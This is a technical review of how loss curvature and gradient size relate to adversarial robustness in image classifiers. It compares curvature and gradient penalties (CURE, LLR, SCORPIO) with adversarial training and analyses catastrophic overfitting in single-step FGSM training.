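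A high learning rate stabilised the gradient at least as much as adversarial training did, without any adversarial examples. However, the adversarial training used only one attack step. The comparison also covers clean accuracy but not accuracy under attack, so it doesn't show that a high learning rate makes a network robust. It does show that ordinary training choices can change input curvature a lot, which makes the missing control in the fine-tuning experiment more important.

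The bound holds only from parameters to inputs, so a loss that is flatter in input space need not be flatter in parameter space. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) proves a correspondence in both directions, but for changes in the model's output rather than for curvature. For example, in a linear unit w·x, changing the weights by Δ has the same effect on the output as changing the input by some δ with w·δ = Δ·x. The shortest such δ has length |Δ·x|/‖w‖, so a low loss throughout a neighbourhood of x ensures a low loss for small enough changes to w. How large those changes can be depends on the network's Jacobian and the data.

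## Whether penalising curvature directly makes networks robust

Measurements on adversarially trained networks can't show whether low curvature produces robustness or just accompanies it. A more direct test is to lower the curvature without adversarial training and then attack the network, which should be robust if the curvature view is right. Several groups have tried this, and most report large gains. The results are hard to interpret, though, because nearly every curvature penalty also makes the loss less steep, and some of the penalties are adversarial training in a slightly different form.

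### CURE

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed a penalty called CURE (for "curvature regularisation") to find out whether low curvature is the main effect of adversarial training or a by-product. They start from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H and simplify it:

1. The sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random vectors z whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, so there is no need to compute the eigenvalues.
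2. The difference (∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x))/h approximates Hz, so there is no need to compute H either.
3. Averaging over many random z would still take many gradients per image. Only a few eigenvalues are large, and the gradient tends to line up with the top eigenvector, so they use the single direction z = sign(g)/‖sign(g)‖₂.
4. The factor 1/h² is a constant, so they absorb it into the weight of the penalty.

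This leaves

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

For the function 3a + 4b + 3a² + 4ab + 3b² at the origin, the penalty is 100h². The sum of all squared eigenvalues, multiplied by h² for comparison, is 104h², so the one direction penalised captures nearly all of the curvature. But it captures none if g = (1, 0) and H is diagonal with entries 0 and 10, which makes the penalty zero. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, penalising one direction seems to have worked, because the estimated sum over all directions fell during training.

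The step length h matters a lot, but its scale is unclear in the paper. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use h = 1.5 for CIFAR-10 and give the pixel range as 0 to 255. On that scale, the step is about 300 times shorter than a full perturbation at 8/255. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would be nearly as long as the full perturbation (1.74), which fits better with their argument for measuring curvature over a sizeable neighbourhood.

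They fine-tuned ordinarily trained networks for 20 epochs on the clean loss plus the penalty. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 as the attack.

| Network and test | Ordinary training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer, clean | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
| 18-layer, PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Wide 28-layer, clean | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
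| Wide 28-layer, PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The adversarial training figures are those Mądry and colleagues reported for their narrow and wide networks, so the training recipes differ from CURE's. CURE reached 83% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training on the smaller network and 90% on the larger one. On SVHN at 12/255, robust accuracy was 28.4% with CURE, 33% with adversarial training and 0.9% with ordinary training.

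Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues checked for gradient masking, although a penalty that removes curvature should make it less likely, since strong curvature can mask gradients. Running PGD for 40 or 100 steps lowered the wide network's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates a direction from loss values alone. SPSA should have done better than PGD if the network's gradients had been misleading, but it did worse, leaving the accuracy at 44.5%. On a batch of 1,000 images, the two attacks reached similar losses on all but a few.

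"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" offers two explanations for the remaining gap between CURE and adversarial training. Adversarial training may have higher-order effects that a second-order analysis leaves out, or the chosen values of h and the penalty weight may have been poor. The curvature profile after CURE was very similar to the profile after adversarial fine-tuning, and robust accuracy rose as curvature fell during training. The paper concludes that lower curvature drives the robustness of adversarially trained networks.

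The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because CURE doesn't penalise curvature alone. The overconfident linear model, with a margin of 20 and a margin gradient of length 100, shows this when z points along g (which, according to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, gives almost the same results as using the sign). Its loss is nearly flat at x but has a slope of about 100 at a distance of 0.3 along z, so the penalty is about 10,000. A penalty on the squared gradient at x + hz would give the same value. For any image that the model classifies very confidently, CURE is therefore close to a gradient penalty at a nearby perturbed point, and the network can reduce it by making its logits less steep. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report the size of the gradient before and after CURE, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from less steep logits.

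### Local linearity regularisation

Qin and colleagues penalise γ, the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget. Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), minimises the average of

ℓ(x) + λγ(ε, x) + μ|g·δ*|

where δ* is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and λ and μ are weights. The two extra terms come straight from their bound on the change in loss.

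LLR is a weaker test of the curvature view than CURE because it explicitly penalises the gradient along δ* and, like adversarial training, has to search for δ* with PGD on every image. In the main CIFAR-10 runs, this search took 10 or 15 steps.

The linearity term is also closely related to the adversarial loss. When g is close to zero, γ is the largest change in the loss within the budget. For a confidently classified image, the clean loss is close to zero too, so γ is almost equal to the adversarial loss. For the overconfident model at ε = 0.3, both are 10. The two objectives differ more for images where the loss is steep at x, because a loss that rises steeply in a straight line gives a high adversarial loss but no linearisation error.

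Qin and colleagues compared the methods under the same attacks, after retraining each with softplus activations and a better learning-rate schedule. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of up to 8/255. The weak attack takes 20 sign-gradient steps. The strong attack targets the wrong class with the highest logit, and the strongest targets each wrong class separately.

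| Network | Clean | Weak | Strong | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, as published | 80.76 | 39.76 | 38.87 | 37.57 |
| Adversarial training, as published | 87.25 | 48.89 | 45.92 | 44.54 |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31 | 48.56 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11 | 56.76 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| TRADES, retrained | 87.40 | 51.63 | 50.46 | 49.48 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 54.24 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

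The CURE network stayed robust under attacks much stronger than the original ones, and retraining raised its robustness by almost 8 points. The retrained network trails the adversarially trained one by 8.2 points under the weak attack but by only 3.4 under the strongest, because the adversarially trained network loses far more accuracy as the attacks get stronger. LLR overtakes adversarial training for the same reason.

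In a 2019 test on 1,000 ImageNet images, LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attacks of size 4/255, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. LLR needed two search steps per image and took 7 hours to train, while adversarial training needed 30 steps and took 36 hours. But at 16/255, both methods had about 6% robust accuracy, and LLR had much lower clean accuracy.

The most informative experiment for the curvature view is an ablation in which Qin and colleagues dropped the gradient term from LLR and kept only the clean loss and γ. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the strongest attack fell from 51.13% to 49.38%, still slightly above adversarial training. On ImageNet, accuracy under the strong attack fell from 47.0% to 41.3%, so the gradient term accounts for most of LLR's lead there.

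They also trained a network with the linearity term alone and only two search steps. It had 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training gave 0%. With a single search step, the linearity term gave only 1.6%. So a penalty on nonlinearity can work with a weaker search than adversarial training can, but it can still fail if the search is too weak.

Qin and colleagues prove that, for cross-entropy, a small γ usually forces the gradient term to be small as well. Penalising γ therefore still tends to shrink the gradient when their ablation removes the explicit penalty on it, so the ablation doesn't show that linearity by itself is enough.

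### Penalties from the quadratic approximation

Other methods approximate the adversarial loss with the full quadratic, which includes both the gradient and the curvature. SOAR, first presented in *Adversarial Robustness through Regularization* (Ma et al., 2020), uses an upper bound on this quadratic as an alternative to adversarial training.

Tsiligkaridis and Roberts use the quadratic only to choose a perturbation. Let v be the perturbation that approximately maximises g·v + ½vᵀHv within the budget. Their regulariser, SCORPIO, adds a multiple r of

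ℓ(x + v) − ℓ(x)

to the clean loss. If r = 1, the clean losses cancel and the total is ℓ(x + v), which is ordinary training on a perturbed image. In their main ℓ∞ runs on CIFAR-10, r was 1.05 or 1.15. SCORPIO is therefore adversarial training in all but name, with an attack that climbs the quadratic approximation instead of the true loss.

SCORPIO performed almost as well as adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its main version had 50.5% accuracy under 10-step PGD, compared with 51.5% for adversarial training. Longer PGD attacks changed little for the ℓ2 networks, and a gradient-free attack called SimBA beat PGD on only 12 of 1,000 images. The evaluation didn't include AutoAttack, whose mix of attacks and loss functions might have lowered these figures.

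More useful for the causal question is how the other penalties did in the same comparison:

| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ at 8/255 | PGD, ℓ2 at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient penalty | 82.5 | 6.5 | 32.3 |
| CURE | 81.1 | 23.0 | 54.6 |
| SCORPIO | 82.7 | 50.5 | 66.9 |
| Adversarial training | 81.7 | 51.5 | 68.8 |

(The clean accuracies are for the ℓ∞ networks.) CURE clearly beats a gradient penalty here, which supports the idea that curvature adds something. But its 23.0% is far below the 36.3% in the original paper and the 45.4% that Qin and colleagues obtained under a stronger attack. Architecture and activation functions may explain part of this, and tuning probably explains much of the rest, since Tsiligkaridis and Roberts set the penalty as high as they could while roughly matching the clean accuracy of adversarial training. Because CURE's results vary by more than 20 points between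 research groups, they are weak evidence about what curvature can or can't do.

### Penalising only the gradient

The strongest rival explanation is that adversarial training works mostly by making the loss less steep. The gradient penalty's 6.5% in the last table seems to count against this, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed in 2024 that a gradient penalty can do far better. They trained a Swin Transformer, an image classifier with smooth activations, on the clean loss plus a multiple of ε‖g‖₁, the gradient term of the ℓ∞ expansion, which contains no second derivatives. They used only clean images, with the usual augmentations such as random crops and colour changes, and did not search for perturbations.

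The table gives the results on ImageNet under AutoAttack, in per cent. Adversarial training used three PGD steps at 4/255.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 |
| Adversarial | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy, with slightly higher clean accuracy and about 63% of the computation. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

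The evidence suggests that the network's robustness does not come from gradient masking, which is a concern because masking the gradient at x would reduce a penalty on it. Doubling the number of iterations in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks increased the success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding attacks with other loss functions increased it by 0.08. Perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than perturbations computed on the network itself, leaving 63.6% accuracy instead of 54%. If masking had been protecting the network, the transferred perturbations should have been more effective.

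On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with the gradient penalty had 39.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the adversarially trained network had 42.1%. Better tuning of the adversarially trained network might have widened the gap, because its clean accuracy was only 69.8%, well below the 80% or more that is common for networks of this size.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues mostly blame ReLUs for the poor results of earlier gradient penalties. In their 50-layer network, the penalty worked almost as well as adversarial training when the activations were smooth (GeLU or SiLU), but with ReLUs it failed to make the network robust and clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. They also found that training needed an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low starting learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early on. Without these, performance could crash even with smooth activations.

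### Telling slope and curvature apart

These results rule out a strong version of the curvature view, on which training has to target curvature, directly or through perturbed images, to make a network robust. They don't show that curvature is unimportant. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured the gradient and Hessian of the loss at clean validation images and found that the gradient penalty had reduced both:

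| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 28.7 | about 10⁶ | about 10⁴ |
| Gradient penalty | 0.31 | 0.79 | 2.15 |
| Adversarial | 0.31 | 0.75 | 2.17 |

Some of the fall in curvature follows from the smaller gradient. If the gradients of the logits had shrunk by the same factor as the gradient of the loss, about 93, and the probabilities had not changed, the Gauss-Newton part of H would have shrunk by that factor squared, about 8,600. The measured Hessian norm fell by a factor of about a million. These factors are very rough because the average for the ordinary network depends heavily on a few extreme images, but the curvature probably fell by more than the smaller gradient alone would explain.

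The two robust networks have nearly the same average gradient and curvature at the images, but their robust accuracy differs by 4.5 points, so derivatives at x don't explain the whole difference. The theorem on the distance to the nearest adversarial example uses only the loss, gradient and Hessian at x, so it wouldn't explain the whole difference either, unless the slack or the spread across images differs.

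Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards adversarial examples found by PGD and measured the networks along the way. Very close to the starting image, the adversarially trained network had the higher loss. Slightly further away, the normalised curvature of the gradient-penalised network rose well above that of the adversarially trained one, and its gradient and loss then became higher too. Another measure, which compares the loss at random points with the loss at points between them, was also about twice as high for the gradient-penalised network. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to clean images, so that its derivatives look good there but get worse nearby.

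The rise in normalised curvature probably reflects bending in the logits. Reaching the decision boundary sooner could explain higher unnormalised curvature in the less robust network, because the loss curves more there. But in the linear logistic model, normalised curvature is p‖w‖, where p is the probability of the true class, and it falls as the input approaches the boundary.

The gap's growth with the budget suggests the same conclusion. The gap is 0.42 points at 1/255, 1.18 at 2/255 and 4.54 at 4/255, so it grows by a factor of about 3 or 4 each time the budget doubles. A curvature term in the loss would grow by a factor of 4. This is only suggestive, because accuracy isn't proportional to loss and because, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues note, adversarial training at a smaller budget might have done better at that budget.

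*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) found a similar dependence on the budget with a very different penalty. Johnson and Rim use the weights and activations of a ReLU network to compute a few directions in which its output is most sensitive, then penalise its response along them, without taking derivatives with respect to the input. On MNIST, the resulting networks matched 40-step PGD training for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.2% of the image's length, and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind at larger perturbations. Johnson and Rim attribute this to perturbations leaving the region in which the network is linear, since the computed directions no longer describe the network outside it.

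The experiments give reasonable support to the claim that a robust network needs a loss whose slope stays fairly small throughout the perturbation budget, which requires limited curvature as well as a small gradient at x. They don't establish the causal claim by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that lower curvature makes adversarially trained networks robust, because in each experiment the slope could have fallen along with the curvature, and penalising the slope alone recovers most of the effect.

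Changing the architecture can pull the two apart. Srinivas and colleagues report measurements for a standard 11-layer network on SVHN, in a version of their paper titled *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022):

| Model | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.87 | 158.3 | 54.2 |
| Low-curvature architecture | 4.04 | 83.3 | 30.1 |
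| Gradient penalty | 1.85 | 57.5 | 33.3 |
| Low-curvature architecture and gradient penalty | 2.02 | 25.5 | 17.1 |
| Adversarial training | 1.25 | 27.6 | 24.2 |

The low-curvature architecture roughly halved the curvature, but its gradient grew by 41%. The adversarially trained model had the smallest gradient of the five models but not the lowest curvature. In this comparison, adversarial training seems to reduce the gradient more than a curvature-first approach does. The adversarially trained model had slightly higher clean accuracy than the standard one (96.4% against 96.0%), which suggests it was trained with a small perturbation budget. Larger budgets might give a different pattern.

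Properties other than slope and curvature may also matter. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a network so that the gradients of its class logits lined up with the edges in the image. The penalty constrains only the direction of these gradients, not their size. The network kept 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 0% for ordinary training. They take this as evidence that image-like gradients cause robustness to a significant extent. But the training could also have reduced the slope or curvature of the loss as a side effect, and CURE is hard to interpret for the same reason. The result was also fragile, since closely related penalties on other versions of the gradient gave no robustness.

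### Curvature of the activation function

Curvature can also be controlled through the activation functions, which cause all the curvature in the logits of a simple layered network. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* found that robust accuracy peaks when the activation function's largest second derivative is between 4 and 10. The peak appeared in three families of smooth functions, two architectures, three adversarial training methods, and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although each setting had only one training run.

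The paper attributes the peak to the Hessian, which was also smallest in this range. But this Hessian is taken with respect to the network's parameters and was measured on ordinarily trained networks, so the measurements concern flat minima in the parameter landscape and don't show whether the loss became flatter as a function of the image. All the networks in the robustness comparison were trained on adversarial examples, so the experiment can't show whether low curvature is enough for robustness without adversarial training.

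If anything, the results warn against assuming that flatter components make a more robust network. One of the families is

σ(t) = t / (1 + exp(−αt))

which has a largest second derivative of α/2. With α = 1 this is a common activation function called Swish, and the CIFAR-10 network had 48.1% robust accuracy. With α = 14, which makes the bend 14 times sharper, it had 54.8%. Standard ReLUs, whose second derivative is effectively infinite at the kink, gave 51.4%. Qin and colleagues used a softplus with a largest second derivative of only 0.25, far below the supposed best range. In their larger CIFAR-10 network it raised the robust accuracy of adversarial training from 46.9% to 49.8% compared with ReLUs, but lowered that of TRADES slightly, from 50.8% to 50.5%.

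The sharpness of an activation function doesn't determine the curvature of the network. If s is the function with α = 1, then σ(t) = s(αt)/α. A network that uses s can therefore compute exactly what a network that uses σ computes, with the same gradient and Hessian at every image, if the weights and biases feeding into each unit are multiplied by α and the weights leading out of it are divided by α. The difference of almost 7 points between α = 1 and α = 14 must come from training, for example from the starting weights or a penalty on large weights, and not from a limit that the activation function places on curvature.

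## Sudden loss of robustness in single-step training

Penalties on curvature also change the slope of the loss, so they are a weak test of what curvature does by itself. Catastrophic overfitting, which happens when adversarial training uses one FGSM step per image to save computation, offers a different test. In the middle of a single training run, the loss stops being linear and the network stops being robust at the same time.

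Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked the collapse in an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At first FGSM was a good substitute for PGD, and the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the loss under FGSM. Around epoch 23, test accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone who monitored only accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, would have thought the network had suddenly become much more robust.

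### Gradient alignment

FGSM is guaranteed to find the worst step if the loss is locally linear, because the gradient is then the same everywhere within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measure how well the gradient keeps its direction:

gradient alignment = E[ cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) ]

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, and η is random noise with each entry drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. The alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are typically perpendicular. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

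Alignment depends on curvature relative to slope, and only on the part of the curvature that turns the gradient, so low alignment isn't quite the same as high curvature. In the linear logistic model, the gradient always points along the same line, so the alignment is exactly 1 however curved the loss is, and FGSM is exact. But if the gradient is tiny, even a slight curvature can turn it a long way.

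The GradAlign regulariser adds a multiple of 1 − cos( ∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η) ) to the FGSM training loss. It prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 at every budget that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tried, up to 32/255, but made training about three times slower because it requires differentiating the input gradient with respect to θ. GradAlign is a cleaner intervention than CURE because it penalises changes in the gradient's direction without directly penalising its size.

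Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at 10/255 in a network with a single layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector that amplifies noise, and its weights grew much larger than the others. On a clean image its output was mostly negative, so the ReLUs after it were mostly off. A little random noise switched nearly half of them on, so the gradient then came from a different set of units. Setting this filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

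### Random starts and shorter steps

Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter, who named catastrophic overfitting in 2020, proposed starting FGSM from a random point within the budget. They recommended taking a step of 1.25ε, then projecting back into the budget. They suggested that the random start works by making the training perturbations more diverse, since FGSM alone always moves every pixel value by the full ε.

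Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by modifying ten-step PGD so that its final perturbation also moved every value by the full ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so diversity of this kind doesn't seem to matter. Their own explanation is that random starts make the perturbation shorter. They prove that for a step size α, its root-mean-square ℓ2 length is

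√d · √( ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε) )

At α = 1.25ε, this length is 0.89ε√d, compared with ε√d for plain FGSM. With a budget of 8/255, that is equivalent to changing each value by about 7/255. The error of a linear approximation grows roughly with the square of the length, so the error would be about a fifth smaller than for plain FGSM.

If random starts help by making the perturbation shorter, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should work just as well, and it did. With early stopping, accuracy under PGD at 8/255 was 45.35% for the shorter step, 45.60% for random starts and 36.35% for the full step. Random starts also only delay the loss of robustness to larger budgets. They raised the largest budget at which training still worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 the network again had 0% accuracy under PGD.

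Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found a case that this explanation doesn't cover. They add noise to the image, then take a full FGSM step from the noisy image, without counting the noise towards the budget. The step is no shorter than usual, and the total change to the image is typically larger. Yet at 16/255 the network kept 29.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0% when trained without noise. Three other common augmentations (cutout, mixup and CutMix) also gave 0%, so extra variety in the training images isn't enough. Niu and colleagues conclude that noise helps by making the loss more linear. Shortening the step can prevent the collapse at 8/255, but it can't be the only reason that noise helps.

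### A peak that a single step jumps over

The second-order expansion suggests how a network could defeat FGSM without becoming robust. Let s = sign(g), and follow the loss along the FGSM direction:

ℓ(x + ts) ≈ ℓ(x) + t‖g‖₁ + ½t² sᵀHs

FGSM training uses only the loss at t = ε. The network can lower this loss by shrinking the gradient, which is what adversarial training is supposed to do, or by making sᵀHs negative, so that the curvature term subtracts from the loss. If sᵀHs = −2‖g‖₁/ε, the loss at the FGSM point is the same as at the clean image, but the loss halfway between them is higher by ε‖g‖₁/4. For example, if ε‖g‖₁ = 4, the loss rises by 1 and then returns to its clean value. PGD with small steps can stop near this peak, but FGSM misses it because it takes a single step of size ε.

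If the loss bends down more sharply, the peak moves closer to x and the FGSM point has a lower loss than the clean image. Training on that point then does nothing to remove the peak.

This is an inference from the expansion, not a measurement of H. If it is correct, accuracy along the FGSM direction after a collapse should dip at small steps and recover near the step size used in training. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies that can be used to check this, from attacks with several step sizes on 18-layer CIFAR-10 networks trained at 8/255. The table gives these accuracies in per cent.

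| Attack size | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17 | 0.19 | 70.87 |
| 5/255 | 91.33 | 0.04 | 64.14 |
| 9/255 | 58.07 | 0.04 | 50.86 |
| 13/255 | 49.33 | 0.07 | 40.66 |
| 17/255 | 41.18 | 0.04 | 31.47 |

FGSM computes its direction at x, so the five steps for an image lie on one line, apart from clipping to valid pixel values. The PGD-trained network's accuracy falls steadily along this line. The FGSM-trained network's accuracy dips at 3/255, but at 5/255 it is higher than on clean images, where such networks averaged 83.8%. When Teymourian and colleagues trained with larger budgets, the accuracy peak moved to larger steps. They call this "epsilon overfitting" because the network does well only at particular step sizes.

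The quadratic therefore correctly predicts the dip and the recovery, but it can't describe the whole line. Accuracy falls again beyond 5/255, whereas it should stay high if the loss followed a downward-bending parabola, which keeps falling after its peak. The quadratic also predicts that stepping backwards, against the sign of the gradient, always lowers the loss, but Teymourian and colleagues found that accuracy stayed high 2/255 behind the image and dropped sharply at 6/255. The loss seems to bend down and then up again within a distance comparable to the budget.

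In a ReLU network the downward bend has to come from kinks, so someone who measured H only at x could miss it completely.

A convex loss would rule out such a peak, since a convex function is never higher between two points than at the higher of the two. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, report that the loss around training images becomes roughly convex within ten epochs. They trained those networks with a modified attack designed to avoid the collapse, so their result is consistent with the inference. It suggests that the downward bend is a feature of failed training and that single-step training can avoid it.

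### Measuring the bend during training

Teymourian and colleagues propose a measure of misalignment that costs almost nothing. PertAlign is the cosine between two input gradients:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ℓ(x′), ∇ℓ(x′ + δ) )

where x′ is the image after a random start and δ is the training perturbation. Single-step training already computes the first gradient to find δ. The second requires only extending the backward pass of the parameter update by one layer, to the input.

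For a step δ = αv with α small, they prove that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) ‖(Hv)⊥‖² / ‖g‖²

where (Hv)⊥ is the part of Hv at right angles to g. The proof expands the second gradient as g + αHv and works out the angle between this and g. If the step changes the gradient only in length, the angle is zero. For this reason PertAlign isn't a direct measure of the downward bend. In the one-dimensional loss that changes by δ − 5δ², nothing is at right angles to the gradient, so the cosine stays at 1 until the step passes the peak and the gradient reverses.

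In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall around batch 3,775, and the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly separated around batch 3,825. With 128 images per batch, this 50-batch warning is about an eighth of an epoch. The cosine that GradAlign uses began to fall at the same time as PertAlign, so PertAlign did not give an earlier warning, and its advantage is that it takes less computation.

Their training method, SORA, uses a related quantity that does capture the bend. Let g′ be the gradient after a step of size α along s, and let

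r = s·g′ / ‖g‖₁

For a quadratic loss, r = 1 + α sᵀHs/‖g‖₁, so r is below 1 exactly when the loss bends downwards along the step. In that case, the loss peaks at a step size of α/(1 − r). For example, if a step of size δ changes the loss by δ − 5δ², a step of 0.3 changes the slope from 1 to −2. This gives r = −2, and the formula gives the correct peak, 0.1.

SORA is designed to step to this peak without overshooting it. To avoid extra passes, it uses a running average of r from earlier batches, replaces α in the numerator with a constant, and limits the step to 2ε. It then draws a separate step size for each pixel value, between zero and the estimated best step size.

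The table compares 18-layer networks trained and attacked at 8/255. PathMNIST contains small microscope images of tissue, and N-FGSM is another method that adds noise to the image without counting it towards the budget. All figures are percentages, and robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | PathMNIST, clean | PathMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
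| FGSM | 83.80 | 0.00 | 36.54 | 0.42 |
| GradAlign | 82.40 | 42.49 | 45.71 | 0.77 |
| N-FGSM | 79.05 | 43.95 | 74.86 | 1.90 |
| SORA | 79.90 | 43.83 | 84.88 | 35.54 |
| PGD, 2 steps | 83.78 | 42.30 | 83.49 | 40.84 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.37 | 46.15 | 77.62 | 50.70 |

The CIFAR-10 results provide little evidence about curvature. SORA used the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so its curvature estimate had hardly any effect, and N-FGSM did just as well without one. On PathMNIST, SORA's step size kept changing, and removing the estimate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%. This is good evidence that overshooting contributes to the collapse on that dataset.

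Some caution is needed because Teymourian and colleagues tuned the constant in the numerator partly on PathMNIST. Raising it from 0.02 to 0.05 lowered accuracy under PGD to 19.90%. Two-step PGD was also more robust than SORA on this dataset and required one extra forward and backward pass.

GradAlign's failure on PathMNIST casts some doubt on the idea that lost alignment fully explains the sudden loss of robustness. Teymourian and colleagues tried five weights for the penalty, and none gave more than 8.65% accuracy under PGD. GradAlign compares the gradient at x with the gradient at a random nearby point, so it might miss curvature along the attack direction. The penalty might also have failed to keep the alignment high, and the accuracies alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

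### Concentrated gradients and the choice of norm

Mehouachi and Jabari observe that FGSM training collapses under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 but not under an ℓ2 budget of 32/255. They attribute the difference to the shape of the perturbation, since an ℓ∞ step moves every value by the full ε even where the gradient is almost zero.

They measure how widely the gradient is spread with a participation ratio:

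PR₁ = (‖g‖₁ / ‖g‖₂)²

PR₁ is 1 if only one entry is non-zero, and d if all d entries have the same size. The cosine between g and sign(g) is √(PR₁/d), so a concentrated gradient points in a very different direction from the FGSM step. In a CIFAR-10 network, PR₁ dropped sharply when the collapse began.

Curvature may be one reason concentration is dangerous. A perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ, and an entry of the gradient changes sign if its change is larger than the entry and has the opposite sign. If most entries are tiny, even a modest H can reverse many of them, and FGSM then uses the wrong sign for those pixels. A drop in PR₁ could therefore make FGSM unreliable without any rise in curvature.

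The difference between norms also has a simpler explanation. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ perturbation has an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, while the ℓ2 budget of 32/255 allows only 0.125. The ℓ2 perturbation is about 14 times shorter, so curvature affects it much less, whatever its shape.

The same ambiguity affects their remedy, which trains on ℓp perturbations and chooses p for each image. They lower p when the gradient is concentrated, which brings the step closer to the gradient's direction but also shortens it. When they fixed p, training eventually collapsed at values of 32 and above, while low values were stable but less robust.

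On ImageNet at 6/255, the adaptive version kept 19.79% accuracy under PGD, compared with 17.12% for N-FGSM and 0.08% for plain FGSM. At the same perturbation size, however, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw a collapse with random starts but not with plain FGSM. The networks Mehouachi and Jabari compared started from pretrained weights, which may partly explain the conflicting results.

### Drifting weights

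In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) looks for the explanation in the network's weights instead. Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 and saved two versions of the network every 100 batches: the current weights, and a running average that favours recent weights.

Between two checkpoints on either side of the collapse, the current weights fell from 44% to 11% accuracy under ten-step PGD, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44–46% under the same attack throughout. (Pan first recomputed the batch-normalisation statistics for the averaged weights, without which the effect disappears.)

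Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from their averaged values to their current ones, recomputing the training attack at each point. On paths from after the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell by 69–77% of its starting value. The training loss never varied by more than 7.5% along any path, and it was no lower at the collapsed end. Pan concludes that the network collapses because its weights drift, rather than because it finds a better solution. The drift barely changes the training loss, so training doesn't reverse it.

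The 7.5% figure may make the path look flatter than it is. Pan's training used label smoothing of 0.4, which under the usual definition with ten classes sets the target probability to 0.64 for the true class and 0.04 for each of the others. The lowest possible loss is then 1.44, and a uniform guess has a loss of 2.30. If the reported training loss includes the smoothing, a band of ±7.5% around 1.8 is 0.27 wide, nearly a third of the distance between a perfect fit and a uniform guess. The path also starts from the averaged weights, so it doesn't directly show whether the training loss at the current weights fell during the collapse.

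Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their average whenever accuracy under PGD on held-out images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan applied this to a stronger single-step method, which penalises differences between the logits on clean and perturbed images. Without the rule, that method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs. With it, none of the four runs collapsed, and accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.45%. Only one run triggered a reset. When Pan repeated that run with a threshold of 10 points, the reset came an epoch later and the network ended at 7.94%.

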